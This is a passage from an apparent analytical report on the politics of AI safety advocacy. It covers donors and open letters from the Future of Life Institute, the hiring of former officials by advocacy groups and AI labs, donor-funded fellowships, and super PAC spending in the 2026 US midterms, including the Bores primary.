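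The founders' existing beliefs seem to explain the institute's demand better than money does, and GPT-4 seems to explain its timing. The money mostly paid for more publicity. Spending on marketing and communications rose from just under $1 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and to $5.8 million in 2025. The institute also gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025, so its founders now shape other people's work as donors.

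Buterin provides the better evidence for the endowment claim. In March 2026 he said publicly that the institute had turned towards "cultural and political action as a primary method", quite unlike the plan it had shown him. He had already raised his concerns privately several times. He fears that the approach leads towards a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one "good-guy" company with global dominance. He also thinks governments will exempt their own security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. By his account, the institute answers that AI is advancing quickly and somebody has to counter the companies' lobbying.

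Buterin is the institute's largest donor by far, but he could not change its course. A group that needed his next donation would have had to take his disagreement very seriously. In September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Buterin disagreed only in part, since he also praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the institute's research on concentrated power.

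The founders have more of this freedom than the staff do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the five directors make sure policy positions match the mission, Buterin has no role in decisions, and Tallinn is the only donor who influences those positions, with one of the five votes. The institute refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the company of its first big donor, Musk. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic falls under the board's conflict-of-interest policy.

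### The open letters

Founders have publicized their messages mainly through open letters, which can set the agenda by drawing attention to a problem or by making a remedy respectable enough for politicians to discuss. The four best-known texts do both, to different degrees.

| Text | Organiser | Request | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, by government order if necessary | Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, in time, more than 30,000 others | No leading lab paused |
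| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 350 at launch, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | A US executive order and the British summit within six months, but no federal law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry; no head of a US frontier lab | No ban; the demand reappeared in the 2026 declaration |
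| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute, with invited groups | Principles on control, concentrated power, children, liberty and company liability | 908 people and 313 organisations | A continuing "pro-human" campaign, but no federal law by December |

The extinction statement was the only one that the heads of the leading labs signed together, and the only one that asked nothing specific of them. It made the danger easier to mention in public, and ControlAI's statement for British legislators opens by citing it. In The Hill's *A campaign plan to put AI regulation in the political zeitgeist* (2023), the political strategist Bradley Tusk wrote that politicians rarely act on a risk just because they know about it, and that the signatories needed a political action committee, a questionnaire for candidates and a draft bill. The absence of any federal law three years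 later supports his view, although nobody can say how much of the executive order would have existed without the statement.

For the October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence and sought signatories far outside computer science. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and with Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The institute also listed five Nobel laureates and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. This meant doing without company leaders. Tegmark says he offered the statement to the chief executive of every US frontier lab, and none signed.

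The March 2026 declaration went further in building a coalition. The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in late January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) describes guests who did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The guest list in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) includes staff of MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI US, along with the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. Attack of the Fanboy, a games and entertainment site, reports that the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders helped draft the declaration, and that the New Orleans meeting ratified work begun at earlier meetings.

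The institute wrote the draft preamble, and the published version matches it. Guests had more influence over the principles. There were 34 at launch, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Many cover subjects that have little to do with extinction, including chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, the labelling of AI-generated content, personal data, monopolies and government bailouts. But the first group repeats the October demand for a prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. A teachers' union or a church that signs for the sake of children therefore also lends its name to the institute's oldest concern. The commitment is loose, since signatories of the New Orleans text agree only with the "spirit" of the principles.

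The AFL-CIO's technology institute published its own statement alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It supported the spirit of the principles but focused on work, refused to concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable, and asked for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, neither of which the declaration mentions. These omissions are weak evidence that the hosts controlled the agenda, since the conservative guests may have objected to collective bargaining more than the hosts did, and the hosts printed the institute's demands on the same page as the declaration.

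It was unclear from the September letter to Senate leaders whether safety groups had widened their own agenda or only collected endorsements. On paper, the declaration covers more issues than that letter. But six months after the declaration, Aguirre's four demands to governments included nothing on jobs, privacy or the labelling of AI content. He was responding to a week of UN speeches about dangerous AI, so it was natural for his demands to be somewhat narrow.

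Ben Cumming, the institute's communications director, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders fighting for the same thing. The newspaper added that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. If Transformer is right that a 2025 poll put existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, the institute needs these allies more than they need it. The declaration's website reports a more favorable survey of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would choose AI described as fast and lightly regulated, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

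### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark also intended the October statement to separate two camps in the AI safety community that had both signed the extinction statement. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) describes these camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it, because it would be uncontrollable, concentrate power or kill everyone.

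He also says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Tegmark thinks most decision-makers don't know about this division and ask only whether someone is for or against AI. He acknowledges that a person's employer doesn't determine which camp they are in. Someone at a leading company told him he would have signed if he hadn't been worried about his career, and Tegmark offered to hold such signatures until enough colleagues had joined.

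One objection is that Tegmark infers too much from a refusal to sign. A commenter who works at OpenAI declined because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and a prohibition might drive the work into secrecy. Another, who had signed in 2023, accepted the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, arguing that free speech and immigration would have failed the same test. Neither had spoken in favour of a race. Tegmark replies to the complaint about vagueness that legislators work out definitions after the political will exists, as they did with laws against child pornography. That is a fair account of how laws come about, but it implies that people who sign may be agreeing to different things.

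Other readers disliked dividing the community into sides. In the discussion under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one argued that two incompatible strategies do not make two groups, since many of the people involved are confused and could still change their minds. Asking them to pick a side may make the division more fixed. A defender of the post answered that the two groups are trying to do very different things, and that the post and the statement break up a "conflationary alliance" that had lumped them together. Both could be right. A clear division helps a legislator who has been hearing about "AI safety" from people with opposite plans, but it also makes it harder for someone at a lab to change sides.

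The most damaging objection is that many people fit neither description. One commenter wanted to try hard for global coordination, prepare for a world where it fails, and keep relatively responsible developers from stopping alone. The Center for AI Safety has campaigned for binding rules without making a ban its main demand. Amodei and the rival lab heads who endorsed his call for a slowdown in September 2026 also fit the scheme poorly, unless they didn't mean it. It would be more informative to ask people in Camp A whether they would stop if every competitor verifiably stopped too. If they would, their disagreement with Tegmark is about what governments can achieve. Otherwise, they disagree with him about whether to build superintelligence at all.

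## What former officials bring, and what it costs

Former officials can claim to know better than founders what a government can achieve. A group may hire one for knowledge of procedure, such as which committee handles a bill, or for access to the official's old colleagues. Or it may want credibility with a political party or the security services, which might ignore the same warning from a researcher in Berkeley. Knowledge of procedure goes out of date slowly, but access lasts only while the old colleagues stay in office, and credibility with one party can become a liability after an election.

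### What clients pay lobbyists for

Most of the good evidence on this comes from commercial lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked former congressional staff who became lobbyists, using the revenue that lobbying firms disclosed every six months from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former staffer.

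Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost revenue when that senator left office. Their revenue showed no clear decline beforehand, dropped sharply in the next half-year and was still about 20% down three years later. These lobbyists knew as much about Senate procedure as before, so their revenue should have held up if clients were paying for that knowledge. Talent and the party's fortunes can't easily explain the drop either, because the study compared each lobbyist with his or her own earlier record and with lobbyists whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. The loss was larger if the senator had sat on a powerful committee, at 36% for Finance and 31% for Appropriations. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither had no measurable loss.

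Knowing what a senator wants and which arguments will work on him is a kind of expertise that loses its value when he leaves office, and the study cannot separate it from friendship. The study also covers former staff, not former members of Congress, and only 88 of them had worked for a senator who then left office. It measures what clients paid for, not whether they got the laws they wanted.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines about 37,000 federal lobbyists and finds that connections and expertise both play a role. Lobbyists tended to change subjects when the politicians they gave money to changed committees, which suggests they were following people rather than issues. But when politicians had contact with lobbyists from the other party, those lobbyists were more often specialists, as one would expect if the politicians wanted information.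 Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, but more consistently for connections. Lobbyists tied to a party also earned more while it held power.

Expertise may help advocates more on AI than on most subjects, because few congressional offices have anyone who understands the technology. An advocate with no connections in the Senate could still get people there to listen by explaining how a model works.

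### Carson and Stewart

The two former congressmen who founded Public First, a network of political committees that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards, differ in what they can offer. Brad Carson left the House in 2005. Few of his former colleagues can still be there, so he probably gets little from old friendships, but his knowledge of procedure is still useful. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he describes members "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and treats their staff as a very important audience. Chris Stewart left in September 2023 after a decade in the House, where he sat on the Intelligence and Appropriations committees. His contacts are more recent, and he is a Republican while Republicans control the White House.

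The table sets out their careers beside those of other former officials who now work on AI, including some outside AI safety advocacy.

| Former official | Post held | Later role | Who funds it | Position taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Democratic congressman; senior Pentagon official | President of Americans for Responsible Innovation; co-founder of Public First | Foundations and individuals; for Public First, Anthropic and others | Guardrails on AI, no top chips for China, no override of state laws |
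| Chris Stewart | Republican congressman | Co-founder of Public First; chair of a think tank's AI team; head of a lobbying firm | Anthropic and others; for the firm, defence companies and foreign governments | Privacy, protection of children, tests before release |
| Jason Matheny | Technology and security adviser in the Biden White House | Chief executive of RAND | RAND's funders, including Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Licences for advanced AI |
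| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Director of Anthropic | Anthropic | The company's |
| Josh Vlasto | Adviser to Senator Schumer | Co-leader of Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | Lighter regulation |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic | The two companies | State testing of models, no rush to regulate |
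| Tony Blair | British prime minister | Head of the Tony Blair Institute | Larry Ellison's foundation, among others | Rapid adoption of AI by governments |

Carson's two organisations have opposite rules about corporate money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* says that the group takes nothing from for-profit corporations, in order to stay independent. The group voluntarily names Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network among its supporters. Public First Action, the non-profit in Carson's other network, accepted $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor in April. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending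 its gifts on elections. Carson had co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation more than two years before Anthropic's gift, so his concern about AI did not come from the company's money, but the company did get the help of someone who had built a reputation for independence while refusing corporate money.

Stewart has more obvious conflicts. He started a lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol, before he left Congress. Federal rules stopped him from connecting clients with his former colleagues for a year, but he could approach the executive branch immediately. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How a former Utah congressman is profiting from Trump’s Iran war* (2026) reports that the firm earned nearly $5 million in under three years from clients including the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the governments of Taiwan, Turkey, Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Its annual income rose from $1.16 million in 2024 to $2.65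 million in 2025. A researcher quoted by the newspaper attributes the growth to Trump's return, which fits what Bertrand and colleagues found about parties in power. Stewart thinks Republican control matters less than he had expected, because his clients need help whichever party is in charge.

He told Deseret News (2026) that he took up AI because of his time on the Intelligence Committee, where he saw the importance of beating China and the risks of Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military intelligence. His concerns are "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". Addressing these concerns would not restrict military AI, and most of his firm's clients have an interest in military spending. This is weak evidence of bias, since most AI safety groups leave military AI out of their main demands. But a group that wanted to add limits on military AI to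 its demands would have to consider whether its co-founder could argue for restrictions his own clients might oppose.

Stewart's access also creates obligations that look bad to outsiders. Public First's Republican committee spent heavily to support Celeste Maloy, his former chief legal counsel, who succeeded him in Congress. Stewart said the committee interviewed her like any other candidate. Her opponent used the endorsement to portray Maloy as part of Anthropic's effort to write its own rules.

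Stewart has standing on the right that Carson lacks. In October 2025, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) announced that he would chair the AI work of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He praised the administration's AI plan in the announcement. The following June, he told Deseret News he was "disappointed" by the White House's move against state rules. Republicans are probably more willing to hear that complaint from him than from a Democrat.

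### Hiring officials at the labs

AI companies can pay more than any advocacy group, and they have hired far more officials. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists senior people who joined the industry after serving under President Biden. Within about a week of publishing the list, the Revolving Door Project had counted more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI. The group argues that the next Democratic administration should not return them to senior posts, especially in AI policy or procurement. Its count includes staff at Amazon and Meta, and the group treats any industry job as suspect, whatever the role. It also accepts that some non-political officials may have lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cuts rather than chosen industry over public service.

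Credibility with one party can hurt a company with the other, as Anthropic has learned. Its early hires included Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on economic policy and national security in the Biden White House. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that such appointments aggravated the people handling AI for Trump. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, was still attacking the company over the hires, as the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026) approvingly reported.

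The company had by then tried to balance its connections. In August 2025 it appointed eleven former senators and defence, intelligence and energy officials to an advisory council, among them the Republican Roy Blunt (Anthropic, 2025). Liddell joined its board the following February, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Neither appointment prevented a Pentagon blacklisting or a dispute over export controls. Both disputes were still going on in August 2026, when Anthropic appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Constantin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026). Anthropic might have fared worse without its Republicans, but a few well-connected people could not settle a real disagreement about what the government should be able to do with the company's models.

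Anthropic and OpenAI both kept recruiting former Trump officials, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Opponents of regulation also hire from government. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* names Vlasto as a leader of Leading the Future. He once advised Schumer, the senator who ran the AI forums. The Innovation Council, a newer group led by a former Trump deputy chief of staff, planned to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). When every side has former officials, their access may give no side much advantage, but a group that hired none would still be at a disadvantage.

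### Fellows on a donor's payroll

Fellowships like the Horizon Institute's move people into government rather than out of it. The donor pays the salary, so the host gets an expert for free. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows, a small sum compared with its research grants.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and non-profits, but not companies, lend staff to federal agencies. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more, and the main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the person on loan. Congress has its own ethics rules for fellows. House rules forbid members to give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns. It is unclear how this restriction applies when the sponsor wants a law it believes would protect everyone, rather than a contract or subsidy.

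Critics in 2023 objected to the fellowship on ethical grounds, apart from the charge that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Open Philanthropy wrote in its description of the fellowship that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". The fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI, while the senator was preparing a plan to license AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent.

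Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government should ideally have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

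Zwetsloot's argument justifies having fellows, but not having one donor pay for so many of them. Stretton's rule would exclude too much. It would also rule out the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which pays for congressional fellows and has views on how much the government should spend on research. Skaggs's request was easier to meet. Horizon already listed its fellows and their placements on its website, but an outsider could still miss the donor funding Horizon.

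Lending staff to the White House matters more than lending them to a single senator. Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Open Philanthropy's money before he joined the Biden administration in 2021. Released documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* indicate that he then used the 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a senior member of the center's staff, to help write AI policy. Some critics call this a conflict of interest because the center's main donor had invested in Anthropic. But Buchanan was also an established scholar of the subject, the kind of person the act exists to recruit. The documents are stronger evidence that a small network staffed the early policy work than that anyone shaped the policy to benefit an investment.

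Matheny went on to run RAND, where he controlled the use of Open Philanthropy's grants, and in September 2023 he became a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He gave up the trusteeship that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The change of administration in 2025 mattered more for the wider network, since connections among Biden's staff suddenly lost much of their value. Similar careers have since led to jobs on the political right. Yusuf Mahmood, who runs policy for Stewart's team at the America First Policy Institute, had been a law clerk for Senator Young and worked part-time on AI at RAND. Young's office and RAND both appeared in the 2023 complaints. Mahmood's colleague Dean Ball came from Trump's White House.

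### Sunak and Blair

Britain has had less trouble with partisan credibility over AI, but its former prime ministers raise more serious questions about money. Sunak hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and created a state institute to test advanced models, while promising not to rush to regulate. In October 2025, fifteen months after he lost office, he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. Acoba, the committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs, told him not to lobby the British government for the companies until July 2026, two years after he left office. Acoba could only advise, and the government closed it in October 2025.

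Sunak set his policy two years before the companies hired him, so their fees do not explain it. But serving ministers who see such appointments may want to stay on good terms with the labs, and nobody can tell whether a minister has softened a decision in the hope of a later job. The institute that Sunak set up tests Anthropic's models, which makes even an innocent appointment uncomfortable.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Larry Ellison's foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells software to governments and computing power to AI companies. The institute urges governments to adopt AI quickly, and its staff work inside several of them, much as fellows do in Washington. Blair may well believe in rapid adoption regardless of Ellison, but the money lets him press the idea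 on many more governments, and Oracle stands to gain when they agree. The institute has also addressed safety. In June 2023 Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI.

### Do former officials prefer familiar remedies?

Officials spend years learning what agencies can do with their existing powers. As advocates, they plausibly favour remedies that governments already have experience delivering, such as tests, licences and export controls, over untried ones. Carson wants to keep the best chips from China. Stewart wants tests before release, Matheny recommended licences, and Sunak set up a testing institute.

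Serving officials have behaved similarly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes companies submitting models for government review before wide release, much as they had under Biden. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says this effectively created a licensing regime, something Congress had never done.

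Some cases also clearly count against the hypothesis. Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, co-wrote a $250,000 government-commissioned report that proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. When the report appeared in March 2024, he left his firm to start what he told VentureBeat was, to his knowledge, the first AI safety super PAC. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a ban that no government knows how to enforce. Carson's own organisation lists "building regulatory muscle" among its principles, an admission that the state doesn't yet have all the skills it needs.

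People who were never officials also propose familiar remedies, as the Center for AI Safety's call for audits and ControlAI's mild statement for British legislators show. What people now need from government seems to predict the remedy they propose better than whether they once worked there. Carson and Stewart need members of Congress to vote for a bill, while Rice and Robinson only had to sign a statement. A fairer test would compare the demands of groups such as PauseAI before and after they hired their first former legislator, and check whether any change came before a bill was in prospect.

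If the hypothesis is even partly right, relying on familiar tools has a drawback. These tools are quick to use because they already exist for other purposes. Export controls, for example, are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so a minister can use them to stop a model without saying what would make it safe.

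## What election money buys

Carson and Stewart set up Public First to counter Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter AI rules. Neither network could afford to contest more than a fraction of congressional seats in the 2026 midterms. Each hoped that the few races it entered would influence politicians elsewhere, a strategy that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

### The deterrence model

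Crypto companies and investors built a super PAC called Fairshake for the 2024 elections. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) puts its spending at $200 million, while Sledge mentions only tens of millions. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few critics. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, mostly on advertisements that did not mention crypto. Both lost, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase concluded that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Congress passed a major crypto law in 2025, but Fairshake was not the only cause, since President Trump had also courted the industry.

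A fund like this needs to attack only a few people if the others are afraid of being next, and it may never have to spend its money if everyone believes the threat. Suppose 100 legislators would like to sponsor an AI bill, a hostile fund can afford to attack five of them, and each would accept up to a 20% risk of being attacked. If all 100 come forward, each runs only a 5% risk, so they all go ahead. But if only four have come forward, a fifth would certainly be attacked and will probably keep quiet. At least 25 would have to come forward together, since five attacks among 25 people give each a 20% risk.

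Safety donors tried to offset the threat by helping candidates the industry attacked. If their help halved the damage from an attack, legislators who would have accepted a 20% risk might accept 40%, and 13 of them would be enough to break the silence. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, described both networks' spending as partly a signal to other politicians. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First was promising to support those who did.

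Some donors were reacting to the crypto industry's sway over candidates in 2024. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and is active among New York's effective altruists, did not want AI companies to have the same sway, and he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. Several donors told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that they gave mainly because they feared the industry would silence candidates, not out of loyalty to a party or a particular policy.

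### Bankman-Fried and Carrick Flynn

Effective altruists had already spent heavily on an election, with a different aim. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy at research institutes but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat him by about two to one.

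The money made Flynn well known, but it also let his rivals complain that a billionaire from outside Oregon was trying to choose its representative. He might have done worse without it, so the result doesn't prove that the spending hurt him, but it does show that $10 million was not enough to elect a candidate who started out unknown. A jury convicted the billionaire, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud after FTX collapsed. The safety donors of 2026 mostly backed politicians who already had a record, and they could say the industry had started the fight.

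### The networks of 2026

| Network | Main known donors | Aim | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | More than $140 million by April 2026, by its own count | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal rules | More than $80 million by the end of June, by its own count | $20 million by the end of June |
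| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, including OpenAI staff | Tougher regulation and the defeat of candidates whom Leading the Future supports | $11.7 million by mid-October | $1.2 million against those candidates by mid-October |

Leading the Future has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Axios reported its announced total of $140 million, which included affiliated groups and was much larger than the donations on public record. Those donations came to $50 million in April, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a figure of more than $75 million in June. The $140 million probably included promised donations, and perhaps money in affiliates that don't have to name their donors.

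At least one large promised donation fell through. The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, but they made only the first payment. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he told OpenAI staff the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had become. He had given as a private person, but some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, the company had declared that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, a group of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

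Curi attributes Brockman's decision partly to this revolt. Researchers at an AI company have leverage over a donor that grantees rarely have, because the company can't easily replace them. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving to Leading the Future, according to an aide. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter.

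### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) in Public First's network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said neither could be used to elect or defeat a candidate at any level of government. The company wanted to make AI policy a more prominent issue and argued that governments should eventually be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

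The company had not mentioned the restriction when it announced the first gift. Many newspapers assumed the money would pay for campaigns, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them until April, when Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The mistake probably helped Public First by making the network look like a match for Leading the Future. That impression could attract other donors and, until somebody tested it, make any threat or promise of protection from the network credible to politicians.

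The restriction may also limit election spending less than it appears to, because Anthropic's gifts could let Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Lawyers usually read the vague limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work as just under half of its spending. If the group had only $40 million from other donors, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost all of the other donors' money on elections and stay under the limit. Transformer suggests that in practice the group may have to stay well below half. Donors can avoid the limit by giving directly to the super PACs, which must disclose their donors.

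Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic has also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). AnthroPAC can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, so it is better suited to maintaining relations with many members of Congress than to deciding a race.

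### Totals that count different things

Published totals for this spending range from $44 million to $250 million, mostly because they include different things. The largest total for AI alone, in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), covers gifts, not spending. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) takes its figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

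| Total | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First on 40 candidates for Congress | To the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the same two networks in primaries | The whole primary season | Sledge |
| $48 million | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors on candidates of both parties | To mid-October | Curi |
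| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | The whole campaign | Stan |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | To September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by the AI and crypto industries together | The whole campaign | White |

The $48 million covers only safety donors, while the $50.7 million covers both rival networks but only in primaries, so the two figures are not totals for opposing sides. Public First's primary spending of at least $20 million is probably in both, so adding them would count that money twice.

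The safety side had less money in reserve but spent more on candidates. By late June its groups had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by Leading the Future and its allies, according to a Transformer count that Rogelberg cites. Public First, which Transformer had worried in April might be a "paper tiger", was the bigger spender in the one race that both networks treated as a test.

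### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, represents part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law, and ran in 2026 for the House seat Jerry Nadler was vacating in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future made him its main target. The group had spent $1.1 million on attacks by February, when Public First's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

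Bores was a slightly odd target for Leading the Future, which supports the RAISE Act in its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties before she signed it. CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. That fits the deterrence model, in which a fund targets the legislator who leads an effort but not those who follow.

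Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending for and against Bores by two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with just over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Rogelberg includes other safety groups and counts $19 million for him and $8 million against. In both breakdowns, safety donors spent more supporting Bores than the other side spent opposing him. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) puts outside spending of every kind at more than $40 million.

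Bores lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. The attacks may have caused his defeat, but Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks helped Bores. He says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and the millions spent on advertisements supporting Bores could also explain the rise.

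Leading the Future gained little on policy either way. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. He has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

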